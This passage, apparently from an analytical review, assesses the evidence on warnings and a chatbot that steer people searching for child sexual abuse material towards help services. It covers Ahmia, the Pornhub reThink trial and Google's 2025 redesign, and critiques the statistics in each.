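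The researchers analysed the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each message a "worth", *w*. With *n* messages, the probability that a person ranks message *i* first is

*wᵢ* / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

The model then removes the chosen message and predicts second place by applying the same rule to the rest, and so on down the list, so it uses the whole ranking instead of only the winner. If seven messages were equally good, each would have a one in seven chance of coming first.

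Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024), a briefing from the fund that paid for this work, summarises the earlier results. People thought texts about the law or harm to children would be best at stopping further searches but weaker at getting anyone to seek help. For that, they preferred texts about relieving distress and having control. One of the most consistently favoured texts described professional help as a way to stop searching and "end feelings of shame, guilt, and anxiety". On Ahmia, a text with almost the same promise belonged to the theme that drew the fewest clicks, and texts about harm drew the most.

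The two methods put people in different positions. Someone ranking messages calmly reads them all side by side and predicts what would work, while an Ahmia user sees one message, wants something else and may give it a second or two. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that a warning here works partly by interrupting the user, so a blunt sentence about harm gets attention that a gentler one doesn't. People ranking messages don't need to be interrupted because they are already reading them.

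The populations also differ. Half of the ranking samples were ordinary members of the public, who had to guess what would influence someone else, and even the screened samples included people who had done nothing illegal. *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (2026) suggests that people who look for CSAM through Ahmia are less experienced than offenders who exchange links in private forums. The harm text's lead among Ahmia's users might not hold among those offenders or the people in the ranking samples.

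Finally, a click is only a small step towards getting help. People who rank a message highly may be imagining someone who enters a programme and stays, but the Ahmia data end when the link opens. If the harm text brought in many people who left at once, and the distress text brought in fewer who stayed, the rankings could be right about which text leads more people to get help, even though the harm text got more clicks. Nobody has followed the people who clicked on each text far enough to find out.

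### What CSAM seekers remember

Surveys of people who search for CSAM reach the right population but depend on respondents' memory and honesty. The 17 per cent click rate in Protect Children's survey of more than 6,000 of them can't be compared directly with the 15.67 per cent on Ahmia's new page, because the survey measured the share of people who had ever clicked, while Ahmia measured the share of warnings that were clicked.

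Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) describes a separate survey of 20,592 people who found the questionnaire when Ahmia blocked their searches. Only 34 per cent recalled ever seeing a warning while looking for CSAM, although all the respondents had just been searching on a site that responds with one. Perhaps many did not regard Ahmia's page as a warning, or thought the question was about other occasions. Either way, a service can't rely on users to report what it has shown them.

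Ofcom, the British regulator that commissioned the survey, adds in its statement *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) that many respondents said they were indifferent to warnings or ignored them, while a significant number said warnings had made them reflect or change. At the end of the questionnaire, more than 2,200 people, about 11 per cent, clicked through to ReDirection. Unlike the survey answers, these clicks show what people did, but people willing to finish a long survey about their offending may be more open to help than those who closed the page.

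Interviews with convicted or arrested people make warnings look less effective, because anyone whom a warning had stopped early would be less likely to be arrested and interviewed. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, a study of people arrested over such images, 14 participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one described clicking past it. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." Such interviews can show how people get past warnings, but not how often warnings work.

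### Choosing the words

A designer can offer help without giving up much deterrence. The therapeutic texts deterred many visitors to the fake pornography site, and on Ahmia even the texts about arrest drew more clicks on the help link than the neutral text did. Mentioning the law does not seem to discourage people from seeking help, at least where they feel anonymous. It might have a different effect on a service where users are identified by name, but no experiment has tested this.

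Any threat also has to be believable, so the line about tracing IP addresses is a poor choice for the dark web. Prichard and colleagues cite a 2011 doctoral study in which a warning that the police might be called seemed less effective to adolescents than to adults, possibly because the adolescents didn't believe it. Prichard's team argues that simply stating the law avoids this problem, but could not recruit anyone under 18 to test this.

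Harm to children is the best-supported theme to start with for a warning that links to help, though the evidence comes from one search engine over ten weeks. The first honeypot experiment found weaker results for warnings about harm, but the findings don't conflict, because its texts described harm to viewers and adult performers and the researchers counted people turning back. The text that did best on the search engine also included a sentence about the reader's own searching, which a service that shows many warnings by mistake would have to drop. Nobody has tested whether the shorter version works as well.

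No one has shown that warnings work better when they combine several themes. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's standard warning covers the law, harm, consequences and help, whereas the Ahmia texts each developed one theme. Adding points may reach more kinds of people, or it may make the link harder to notice. Clicks jumped after Ahmia simplified its page, which is a reason to try removing text or design elements before rewriting them, and to change layout and wording separately, unlike Google, which changed both at once when it redesigned its warning.

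Repeated warnings can lead to habituation, meaning that people respond less after seeing the same message many times. Protect Children recommends rotating texts to prevent this. *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* reports that some potential users of Salus, an app that blocks CSAM on a person's own device, wanted to change the message whenever they liked so that they would not become "numb" to it. Eleven interviewees preferred a neutral notice that content was blocked, 12 wanted directions to support, and four wanted to write their own message, such as a reminder that they could lose their family.

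Ahmia's click rate did not clearly decline over the 70 days of rotating texts, but this is a weak test of whether users stopped paying attention. The confidence interval for the daily change in the odds ran from about 0.99 to 1.00, and a factor of 0.99 a day would halve the odds in 70 days. New users may also have replaced those who had stopped paying attention. A proper test would keep one text fixed for some users, rotate it for others and compare their responses after the same number of warnings. The service would need to recognise returning browsers to do this.

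## The chatbot trial on Pornhub in the UK

The trial of reThink, the chatbot on Pornhub's British site, was the first large test of a chatbot for people who search for CSAM. The site had already been showing these users a static warning for a year. The chatbot's makers hoped that offering a conversation would send more people to Stop It Now and deter more people from searching.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) proposed the project in partnership with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation (LFF), and Safe Online agreed in October 2020 to fund it. The IWF programmed and maintained the software, clinicians and psychologists at the LFF wrote the dialogue, and Aylo provided the website and most of the data. The IWF announced the chatbot in September 2022, six months after it went live.

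The same charity commissioned Scanlan and colleagues, at the University of Tasmania, to evaluate the trial. The five evaluators declared no interests and reported many results that reflect badly on the chatbot, but four of them had also worked on the literature review by Prichard and colleagues, which the Lucy Faithfull Foundation commissioned to help with the chatbot's design. In 2026 the team published a journal version, *The Relationship Between a CSAM Warning Messaging Chatbot and User Behavior on Pornhub*, in *Victims & Offenders*. Its main results match those of the 2024 report, according to Umbach and colleagues' summary.

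The partners changed the intervention several times, mostly in the last four months:

| Dates | Warning text | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2021 to 10 March 2022 | First | No |
| 11 March 2022 to 10 May 2023 | First | Yes |
| 11 May to 7 June 2023 | Second | Yes |
| 8 June to 5 July 2023 | Third | Yes |
| 6 July to 2 August 2023 | Third | No |
| 3 to 31 August 2023 | Third | Yes |

Aylo's daily search figures begin on 14 July 2021, almost five months after the first warning appeared, and have a gap from mid-January to 8 March 2022. The evaluators therefore had only three days of data from the eight weeks before the chatbot launched, when they most needed to know how people searched without it.

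### Buttons and prewritten replies

The chatbot looked like the customer service chat on a shopping or banking site. It told users that it was recording the conversation and asked them not to give personal details. Users who pressed the button to show services saw a list with the helpline, email, live chat and online self-help. Pressing "call" brought up a message that the helpline was confidential and that callers didn't have to give their full name. Smith adds that the chatbot could suggest other organisations, such as a suicide prevention line or the health service's urgent mental health care.

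The Internet Watch Foundation built the chatbot on Dialogflow ES, a Google product for making chatbots, which tries to match each typed message to a prewritten reply. Staff at the Lucy Faithfull Foundation read the logs and added or changed replies throughout the trial, so the chatbot changed slightly between its launch in March 2022 and August 2023. They would have passed any information about a child in danger to the police, but no user had given any by May 2024.

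### From 2.8 million displays to 68 contacts

Very few people took up the chatbot's offer. The table follows the numbers from the first display to contact with an adviser.

| Step | Number | Displays for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displayed | About 2.8 million | 1 |
| User asked for information about Stop It Now | 1,656 | About 1,700 |
| Visit to the Stop It Now website from the chatbot | 490 | About 5,700 |
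| Call or live chat linked to the trial | 68 | About 41,000 |

The 68 contacts came from 46 people, so the chatbot appeared about 61,000 times for each person known to have contacted an adviser. Some of these people may have called without using the chatbot or the link.

The last figure is also uncertain. Scanlan and colleagues got it from notes that helpline staff made when a caller mentioned a chatbot or a message on Pornhub. The count leaves out callers who didn't mention either, and it includes some who said they had seen a warning on other sites, including Facebook and 4chan. The true number was still too small to explain the rise in use of the helpline during the trial. Stop It Now had an average of 920 calls, emails and chats a month over the 32 months of data, and the 68 contacts amount to fewer than four a month. Demand for the helpline had already been growing every year.

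The chatbot's click-throughs understate how many people reached the Lucy Faithfull Foundation from the whole warning page, because they exclude people who used the link in the static warning. The Foundation had set up a separate landing page for British visitors from Aylo's sites, and about 20 per cent of the landing page's new visitors came from the chatbot. Most of the others came from static warnings on Pornhub and other Aylo sites. If the chatbot's 490 visits were a fifth of the total, the total was about 2,450, or fewer than one visit for every 1,000 times the chatbot appeared on Pornhub. The rate for Pornhub alone would be even lower, because some of the visitors came from other sites.

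The chatbot may also have drawn visits away from the static warning instead of adding new ones, since people who were ready to accept help could have clicked the link on the page if no chat window had opened. Traffic to the landing page fell slightly over the study period, despite the new source of visitors. Scanlan and colleagues could not establish whether it would have fallen further without the chatbot.

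### Three different totals

The partners' counts of how often the chatbot appeared don't match. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 2,768,206 chatbot sessions from March 2022 to August 2023. Aylo's Google Analytics account recorded 2,192,096 for the same period, possibly because it was counting users. Aylo also exported detailed session records for one year of the trial, from May 2022 to April 2023, and these contained 2,787,094 displays. That is more than either count for the full 18 months, so at least one of the counts is wrong or measures something else.

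The rate of helpline contacts depends on which count of chatbot displays is used. With Aylo's lower total, the chatbot produced one contact for every 32,000 displays instead of every 41,000. If the session records are right and the remaining six months were about as busy, it appeared around 4 million times and produced one contact for every 61,000 displays.

The widely quoted total of 4,400,960 warnings since 2021 adds 2,208,864 warnings from before the chatbot to Aylo's lower figure of 2,192,096 for the chatbot period. The report uses the higher count when it discusses the chatbot and the lower one in the total. The figure for the period before the chatbot is also incomplete. The number of visits to Stop It Now varies too, from 428 users making 490 visits in the main results to 685 "web referrals" in a later passage. The overall picture is still of a very large number of displays and a very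 small number of contacts, but these discrepancies are a reason not to read much into the exact rates.

### Did people search less?

The share of British Pornhub searches that triggered a warning fell between July 2021 and June 2023, with a standardised slope of −0.719. If time was the only predictor in the model, this slope is also the correlation between the date and the daily share, and a straight downward line would account for about half of the day-to-day variation (0.719² ≈ 0.52). A decline of that size is unlikely to be random noise.

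The cause of the decline is much harder to establish. Nobody has figures from before February 2021, when the first warning appeared, so searches may already have been falling. Aylo also kept updating its list of banned terms, and removing a common word from the list would lower the share even if nobody changed their behaviour. Users could also have learned which words to avoid, or gone to other sites. Scanlan and colleagues accept that several factors may have contributed and conclude that the intervention was responsible "at least in part".

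They also compared the chatbot's first month with the same month a year later and found a lower share of triggering searches in 2023 (*d* = 0.91, conventionally a large effect). This confirms the decline and rules out some seasonal explanations for it. But the chatbot was on in both months, so the comparison doesn't show how searching would have changed without it.

The best evidence for the chatbot itself comes from comparing July in three different years. Scanlan and colleagues treated this as an A-B-A design, in which researchers measure an outcome without a treatment, then with it, then without it again. If the outcome changes and then changes back, the treatment is a more plausible cause.

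| Month | Warning text | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning | Per million searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | First | Not yet launched | 0.101% | 1,010 |
| July 2022 | First | On | 0.080% | 803 |
| July 2023 | Third | Off from 6 July | 0.088% | 875 |

The share fell by a fifth between the first two Julys and rose by 9 per cent when the partners switched the chatbot off. Both changes were statistically significant (*p* < .001 and *p* = .034). The rise is more interesting, because a long-term decline can explain the fall in 2022 but not the rise in 2023.

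Still, the rise reversed only about a third of the earlier fall. By July 2023 the partners had rewritten the warning twice, so users that month saw a different text as well as no chatbot. The timing was not random, and the chatbot was switched off only once, so another event that month could have caused the rise. The figures for July 2021 cover at most 18 days, during which the daily share varied about ten times as much as it did in July 2022. That suggests something else was changing in 2021, perhaps the list of terms.

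The third warning text was shown with the chatbot for four weeks from 8 June, without it for the next four, and with it again until the end of August. Comparing these periods would have been cleaner because the wording stayed the same, but Scanlan and colleagues did not report that analysis. They did compare four longer stages: the warning alone, the warning with the chatbot, the period with the chatbot off, and the period after it came back. Each stage differed significantly from the next, but the first and last did not differ significantly from each other.

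That last result doesn't fit well with the claim that the chatbot reduced searching. If it did, the final stage should resemble the earlier chatbot period, not the warning-only period. The evaluators point out that the last two stages were short, so the analysis could have missed a real difference, but it did find one between those two stages. The report doesn't give averages for the stages or the direction of the change when the chatbot returned. If the share in August 2023 was close to its 2021 level, searching went up after the chatbot came back.

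Smith reports that the evaluators thought the chatbot was switched off too briefly for a reliable analysis, but writes in the paper's summary that searches rose again when it was turned off. Scanlan was more confident in an interview for WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, where he pointed to the fall in searches and added, "So the deterrence messages do work." The headline went further than he did, although the trial counted millions of displays and did not establish how many people stopped searching.

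### What the 82 per cent means

The trial's best-known result, from the year of session records, is that one warning was enough in 82 per cent of cases. Of 2,178,513 sessions with at least one warning, 1,784,093 had exactly one. Scanlan and colleagues called these the "desist" group. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page presents the result as proof that a single warning deterred these users. Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply the percentage to "2.8 million users", but it describes about 2.18 million browser sessions, and 2.8 million is the number of displays.

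Even if warnings had no effect, most sessions with a warning would contain only one if triggering searches were rare. Suppose that every session contains 25 searches, about the average for sessions with one warning, and that each search has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a warning, regardless of what happened earlier in the session. Among 100,000 sessions, about 2,470 would have at least one warning, and about 2,440 of those (99 per cent) would have exactly one.

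With *n* searches and a chance *p* for each, the share of triggered sessions with only one warning is

*n·p·(1 − p)*ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The real figure was lower than 99 per cent because someone who has searched for CSAM once is far more likely than the average visitor to do so again. But suppose that each search by such people had a 1.6 per cent chance of triggering a warning, 16 times the rate in the first example. About 82 per cent of sessions with a warning would then have just one, even if the warning deterred no one. The 82 per cent figure could therefore have occurred whether or not the warning worked.

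The session tables in the report support this reading. In 796,525 sessions, the user's first action on the site was a search that triggered a warning. Of these sessions, 92 per cent had only one warning, compared with 76 per cent of the rest. This is probably because the sessions that began with a warning were short, which left fewer chances to trigger another. Those with a single warning contained fewer than three searches on average, compared with 40 in the single-warning sessions of the other group.

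By a rough estimate from the same tables, these users made about 1.9 million further searches after their first warning, and roughly 5 per cent of those set off another warning. The rate across the whole site was around 0.1 per cent, so these users remained much more likely than other visitors to search for banned terms. Nobody collected data on what similar Pornhub users do when they see no warning, so researchers can't tell whether the warning lowered the 5 per cent rate.

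Another problem is that a cookie defines each session, and private browsing deletes it when the user closes the window. Someone who makes one banned search in a private window on Monday and another on Tuesday would appear in the data as two sessions that each stopped after a single warning. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that people looking for CSAM use private browsing more than others do. They acknowledge that they counted some people more than once, but argue that single warnings are too common for this to fully explain them. That is probably right, though it doesn't answer the objection that single warnings would be common anyway.

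The evaluators also divided the searches in each session into four equal parts to see when the warnings appeared. In sessions with one warning, it came in the first quarter more often than in any other, which they thought might be a sign of desistance. But in 41 per cent of these sessions, the triggering search was the first thing the user did, so the warning had to fall in the first quarter. Even if the other warnings had been spread evenly, more than half of the total would have come in that quarter. Sessions with several warnings are more informative. In those with up to seven, triggering searches made up a slightly smaller share of the last quarter than of the first.

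Even a real drop in repeated searches might not be due to the message. Pornhub returned no videos for a banned term, and people tend to stop searching for terms that return nothing. The trial had no group of users who got an empty results page without a warning, so it can't separate the effect of being blocked from the effect of the text or the chatbot.

Users who triggered a warning often stayed on Pornhub and opened videos there. Those who started with a banned search opened about as many as the others, an average of around 150 per session. A few very heavy users raise that average, and users did not always watch the videos they opened. Smith finds some reassurance here that users did not all leave to look for CSAM elsewhere. They could have done both, however, since data from a Pornhub session do not include what the same person opens in another tab.

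### Where the conversations failed

The chatbot usually worked well for the 80 per cent of users who pressed buttons, but it did much worse when people typed. Scanlan and colleagues could read only 132 of about 1,650 conversations, because Google's system kept full logs for just 30 days and made it hard to export older ones. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation supplied the 132 from its own records, which covered five months between July 2022 and May 2023.

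The evaluators judged that the chatbot handled half of the typed conversations appropriately and that the other half went wrong in some way. If typed conversations made up a fifth of the sample, as they did of all conversations, only about 13 went wrong. That is enough to show that the problem existed but not to measure how common it was.

Many of the people who typed messages to the chatbot were annoyed. They wanted the videos they had searched for, and some didn't seem to know that the material was illegal. One asked, "Can I please watch what ever I want on PornHub?" Others swore at the chatbot or tested it with odd questions. Few prewritten replies would have persuaded them, and the evaluators saw a risk that irrelevant answers would make the service look like a joke.

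The more serious failures involved people who might have been asking for help. One user typed "why i like young girls?" This could have been a taunt, but someone troubled by their own attraction might also ask a chatbot this before daring to ask a person. An adviser could have responded to either possibility. In an example from Smith's paper, a user asked how to stop watching pornography, without mentioning children. The chatbot first replied that viewing sexual images of under-18s is illegal and harmful, which the user could easily have read as an accusation. Only then did it give a useful referral to services for people worried about their use of pornography.

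The chatbot gave unhelpful answers because its makers had limited its script for safety. Scanlan and colleagues recommended that a future version be more adaptable and show empathy "without being therapeutic". They also thought some users needed a different service, and suggested adding the Samaritans, a British charity for people in emotional distress, to the warning page. The chatbot could already mention other organisations during a conversation, but most users never started one.

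### A fading response

Interest in the chatbot declined during the trial. Requests for information about Stop It Now fell faster than the number of displays, most noticeably after the first three months. Visits to the website from the chatbot surged at the start and then settled at a lower level. When the partners switched the chatbot back on in August 2023 after four weeks off, visits returned to about the level before the break, without another surge.

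Scanlan and colleagues suspect habituation, since many of the people who saw the chatbot had probably seen it before. Alternatively, the users most willing to accept help may have clicked in the first few weeks and stopped searching, leaving a group that was less willing from the start. This explanation fits the numbers equally well, and would mean that nobody's response had weakened and that the falling rate was partly a sign of success. The evaluators couldn't test it because Aylo held the search records, the Internet Watch Foundation held the chatbot logs, and nothing linked the two.

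Mega saw a similar decline. Its warning went live in May 2024, and between 1 and 2 per cent of the people who see it click through to Stop It Now, but Smith and colleagues report that this rate has gradually fallen. They attribute the falling number of clicks partly to Mega's success in removing CSAM, and suggest that habituation is one reason the rate has fallen. The two explanations offered for Pornhub also apply here.

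Smith and colleagues argue that new versions of a warning can reverse habituation, and they cite Bing as one example. Microsoft moved Bing's warning from the bottom of the results page to the top, named Stop It Now explicitly and added the word "confidential". The British click-through rate then rose by 47 per cent. This is a good result for Bing, but it doesn't show that novelty caused the rise, because a clearer offer in a better position should attract more clicks even from people who have never seen a warning before. A test of novelty would need to change the warning without improving it, for example by showing the same text in different colours.

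The evaluators' main recommendation for Pornhub was to add variety by changing the warning regularly, showing returning users a different first message, and including short films from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's advertising campaigns. Smith suggests designs that require the user to do something, such as press a button to close the message.

### The users who kept searching

A small number of sessions contained many warnings, in some cases more than 50. Scanlan and colleagues called these the "persist" group. They gave its size as 5,637 sessions in one place and as 0.15 per cent of all triggered sessions in another, but the two figures describe different groups. The 5,637 sessions are 0.26 per cent of triggered sessions, which roughly matches the number with seven or more warnings. The 0.15 per cent figure matches the number with at least eight, about 3,400 sessions.

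In these sessions a much larger proportion of searches triggered a warning. Users with one warning averaged about 25 searches, so one search in 25 was for a banned term. Users with ten warnings averaged about 115, or one banned search in every 11 or 12. From the eighth warning onwards, the evaluators found no decline between the first and last quarters of a session.

Some people in the "persist" group returned every few days for weeks, rather than typing one banned word after another in a single evening. The average session with ten warnings lasted 42 days, compared with 15 days for sessions with one, and these people saw so many warnings partly because their browser kept the cookie for so long. Automated programs may account for some of the heaviest activity. The "persist" group could also be larger than it appears, because a persistent user who cleared their cookies each time would be spread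 across dozens of sessions in the "desist" group.

Smith describes the persistent users as not yet ready to change, and argues that the message would be more likely to sink in eventually if they saw warnings in more places. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on habituation, which Smith also accepts. People may tire of one message in one place but still notice different messages across many services. No study has tested this by following the same people across several sites.

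### What came after the trial

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation took over the chatbot in 2024 and made it part of Project Intercept. In May 2026 it was still running on Pornhub's British site, and the Dutch version was running in Belgium. The charity hopes to offer it to other pornography sites and adapt it for social media, games and file-sharing services. The charity has also proposed experiments aimed at users who ignored the original.

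The planned generative version is meant to fix the problem with typed messages, and Smith and colleagues expect to deliver it before Project Intercept ends in June 2027. It could respond to the man who asked how to stop watching pornography. But hardly anyone in the trial started a conversation, so the new version would also have to get more users to start one if it is to bring many more people to Stop It Now.

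Project Intercept is preparing A/B tests of different messages with two companies, which would avoid the weakness of comparing one July with another. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University have been analysing what users of a major pornography site did before and after they saw a warning, and the charity planned to publish the results in 2026. The analysis should show what people do next better than a count of single warnings does, but measuring deterrence would still require a comparison with users who searched for the same terms and saw no warning.

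## Google Search's switch from reporting links to offers of help

The Pornhub trial had no comparison group, so its evaluators couldn't tell what users would have done without the chatbot. Researchers had a better opportunity for comparison in February 2025, when Google rewrote its warning in some countries while people in others saw no warning. Google had by then spent more than 11 years warning people who searched for CSAM.

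### The 2013 warnings

In July 2013 David Cameron, then the British prime minister, called on Google and Microsoft to act against CSAM in search results. That November Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, announced in *Protecting children from sexual abuse* (2013) that the company had cleaned up the results of more than 100,000 queries and was showing warnings on more than 13,000. The American warning stated that such images were illegal and gave a contact for reporting them or finding help for a child, but it offered nothing to searchers worried about their own behaviour.

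*Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) used Google's public data on search trends to estimate the effect of these measures. The study followed 72 English terms closely tied to CSAM and left out ambiguous ones such as "Lolita", which is also the name of a novel and a perfume line. Searches for these terms fell by 67 per cent in about a year from July 2013, while searches for 100 adult pornography terms stayed level. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar controls, searches for the CSAM terms did not fall.

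The Yandex figures make a worldwide loss of interest unlikely. They also suggest that few people switched to Yandex, though Steel acknowledged that people could have moved to the dark web or file-sharing networks. The warnings can't have caused the whole fall, because it began about four months before Google announced them. Cameron's demand had made international headlines, which may have frightened some people off, and Google was removing results as well as adding warnings. Steel accepted that no single event could be shown to be the cause, but concluded that the companies' efforts had "a rapid and significant impact".

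Google later gave a larger figure that is harder to check. *Continuing the fight against child sexual abuse online* (Chaudhuri, 2018) reported a thirteenfold reduction in these queries, or about 92 per cent. Chaudhuri, a Google product manager, credited the filtering and the warnings together and did not explain how the company measured the fall.

### The redesign

Before February 2025, the warning in most countries directed people to hotlines for reporting CSAM. Only some countries had helplines for people worried about their own searching, and these appeared behind a "learn more" link. The British version did link directly to Stop It Now, but below a prompt to report images to the Internet Watch Foundation.

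During the Covid-19 pandemic, a change meant to simplify Google's warning accidentally removed that British link to Stop It Now, and clicks fell from about 200 a week to zero. Smith and colleagues report that traffic returned immediately when Google restored the link in autumn 2020, and at times reached double its old level. The click counts don't measure how many people found the helpline another way while the link was missing, but the episode shows how easily a routine edit can remove the only direct route to help. In 2024 Google introduced a new warning in Ireland that put support behind several layers, and very few people clicked through.

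In March 2024 Google held a design workshop with ten outside practitioners and academics from seven countries, who specialised in deterring searches for CSAM or treating people at risk of abusing children. Google researchers, product managers, policy analysts and engineers also took part. The group had to consider how much text would fit on a phone. The final design uses drop-down menus and opens with the offer of help, with victim support and reporting further down. The group kept the statement that CSAM is illegal, gave more weight to the consequences of searching for it, and chose language intended to reduce the stigma and fear that stop people from asking for help.

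On 12 February 2025 Google introduced the new warning in 11 countries. In ten of them it linked to a local service:

- Stop It Now in Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands, the UK and part of Belgium;
- SeOS for French speakers in Belgium;
- Talking for Change in Canada;
- STOP in France;
- Kein Täter werden ("Don't become an offender") in Germany;
- Safe Network in New Zealand;
- Help Wanted in the United States.

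Google had not found a suitable partner in South Korea, the eleventh country. Twelve days later it made smaller changes to the wording in ten more countries, including India, Brazil and Mexico, where the warning offered only reporting hotlines and victim support. Spain and Colombia, also in this second group, have services for people worried about their own behaviour, but Google had not partnered with those services. Eleven of the 21 countries with a warning still had no direct link to such a service, although Smith and colleagues write that Google unified its warnings globally.

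### Difference-in-differences

A simple comparison of searches before and after 12 February would mix the effect of the new warning with everything else that changed at the time. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a group that did not get the new warning. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of sessions in which someone searches for CSAM again after a first attempt:

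| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the new warning | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Comparison countries | 30% | 29% | −1 point |

The estimated effect is a fall of 4 points:

(35 − 40) − (29 − 30) = −4

The two groups can start at different levels. The method assumes only that both would have changed by the same amount without the new warning. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. Suppose a news story would have lowered the figure by 3 points in the first group anyway, but by only 1 point in the comparison countries. The warning's true effect would then be 2 points, and the method's estimate of 4 points would be twice as large.

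Nobody can test this assumption directly because, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, it concerns what would have happened in the first group without the change, which cannot be observed. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the change. This check is useful but indirect, and with only a few weeks of earlier data it can easily miss a real difference.

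### Fewer repeated searches

Umbach and colleagues applied this method to a random sample of about 10 per cent of the Google sessions that contained at least one flagged search, with extra sessions from places with small numbers. The data ran from 17 January to 20 May 2025. The treated group was 696,653 sessions from nine of the 11 countries. They left out South Korea, which had no help link, and the UK, which already had one.

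The comparison group was the 371,673 sessions from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where there was no warning. Umbach and colleagues chose these countries because they resembled the countries with the warning in internet access, reliance on Google, laws against CSAM and the availability of anonymous treatment.

The new warning reduced the share of sessions with a repeated CSAM search by 3.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), compared with what the trend in the comparison countries predicted. The effect became statistically significant about two weeks after the launch and was stable from about week seven. Umbach and colleagues don't report the starting rate, so the proportional reduction is unclear. It would be about a tenth if people had been searching again in 40 per cent of sessions, and nearly a fifth if they had been doing so in 20 per cent.

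When the researchers compared only European countries with each other, they found a larger fall of 5.6 points (4.3 to 6.9). Slightly under half of the treated sessions came from Europe, so a rough calculation puts the fall in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States at about 2 points. It is unclear from the published results whether the warning worked better in Europe or the five comparison countries were a poor guide to trends elsewhere.

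News stories distorted the estimates for the fifth and sixth weeks. Besides the Danish politician's arrest, Austrian police took action against a gang that attacked gay men while claiming to hunt paedophiles. Both events probably added sessions with a single flagged search in the comparison countries. This made the new warning look less effective in those weeks, so the stories can't explain the overall fall. But they show that one event can shift the figures for a whole group of countries. The confidence interval is therefore probably too narrow, because it is based on more than a million sessions even though Google changed the warning on a single day in only nine countries.

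A third analysis could have reduced this problem by comparing people within the same countries. Its comparison group searched in languages for which Google had no new warning, such as Spanish in the United States or English in Germany. But the two groups were already on different trends before the launch (*p* < .05), so Umbach and colleagues abandoned the analysis. The study therefore lacks a comparison between groups exposed to the same national news. The different trends don't refute the main result, because people who search in a second language may be a bad comparison group.

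The main and European analyses passed the same test (*p* = 0.33), but with about three weeks of earlier data, passing is weak evidence that the trends were parallel. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises researchers to report how likely the test was to detect a relevant difference, and how much their conclusions would change if the trends were not quite parallel. Umbach and colleagues reported neither. Using the test to decide which analyses to continue is another problem. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) cites several studies in which such preliminary tests led to biased estimates and confidence intervals that missed the true value too often.

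The earlier period was short because the researchers could use data from only the previous 90 days and did not agree on the comparison countries until 17 April, two months after the launch. They acknowledge that more weeks of earlier data would give more confidence in the comparison.

### Clicks and visits to help services

Users clicked a button for a help service in 0.73 per cent of the treated sessions, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. This rate appears to include sessions from before the launch, when most countries had no button. If sessions were equally common throughout the period, the rate after the launch was about 0.9 per cent. Umbach and colleagues call the figure low compared with click rates for subjects such as suicide, and point out that people often take time to seek treatment.

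Clicks could explain only about a quarter of the 3.8-point fall, even if every user who clicked would otherwise have searched again. Most of the people who stopped searching must have done so without following a link. Counting only clicks would therefore miss most of the new warning's apparent effect on searching.

The British figures are a better test of the redesign's effect on clicks, because the old British warning already had a button for Stop It Now. The share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5 per cent in the month before the launch to 1.7 per cent in the month after. There was no comparison group, but the share is unlikely to have tripled by coincidence just as Google moved the offer to the top.

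Five services also shared daily counts of visits to their websites. Umbach and colleagues analysed each service's counts as an interrupted time series, and visits to all five jumped at the launch. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Country | Visits counted | Extra visits a day at launch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | From Google's warning | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
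| Australia | From Google's warning | 6.0 | 4.1 to 7.8 |
| Canada | From any source | 6.2 | 3.0 to 9.4 |
| UK | From Google's warning | 33.4 | 23.5 to 43.2 |
| Germany | From Google, including ordinary results | 57.9 | 7 to 108 |

The British jump of more than 230 visits a week is larger than all the weekly traffic the link brought before Google accidentally removed it during the pandemic. Some increase was almost guaranteed in Ireland and Australia, because Google had added a prominent link where there had been little or no direct route. The German estimate is very uncertain. Social media campaigns may have affected traffic before the launch, and the gain seemed to shrink by 1.7 visits a day, which would erase it in about five weeks, although that decline could be due to chance.

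France's service, STOP, supplied only weekly totals. It averaged 70 visitors a week in the first six weeks of 2025 and 179 a week in weeks 8 to 20. Visits had begun to rise in January, so the new warning may not have caused the whole increase.

There are no reliable figures for the United States because Help Wanted changed web providers early in 2025, which reduced the quality of its data. The counts also leave out people who dialled a phone number they saw in the warning.

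### What the comparison can and can't establish

Umbach and colleagues compared two warnings, so the 3.8 points measure how much better the new one worked than the old one. The total effect of having a warning could be much larger. Comparing the treated countries with the countries that had no warning can't show that total effect, because their rates of repeated searching may have differed for many other reasons.

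A Google session lasts a day at most, so someone who stopped after seeing the warning and returned the next morning would count as a success on the first day. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may have been temporary, and that a person who gave up looks the same in Google's logs as one who opened a dark web browser. The sample could also miss some of the benefit because it includes only sessions with a flagged search. A person who saw the new warning once and never searched for CSAM again would not appear in the later data.

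Umbach and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the new wording from that of the links. The ten countries in the second group got new wording without new help services, which might have isolated the effect of the wording, but the researchers found no suitable comparison group for them.

Google considers the data commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with other countries or assumptions. Three of the 14 authors work for Google, including Griffin Hunt, a Google Search product manager whom Nominet quotes on the new warning's success. Most of the others are academics, including Steel, but Donald Findlater works for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, whose helpline the British and Irish warnings promote. These interests are a reason to want an independent check. However, the authors published the failed analysis, described the effect as small and cautioned readers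 against overinterpreting it.

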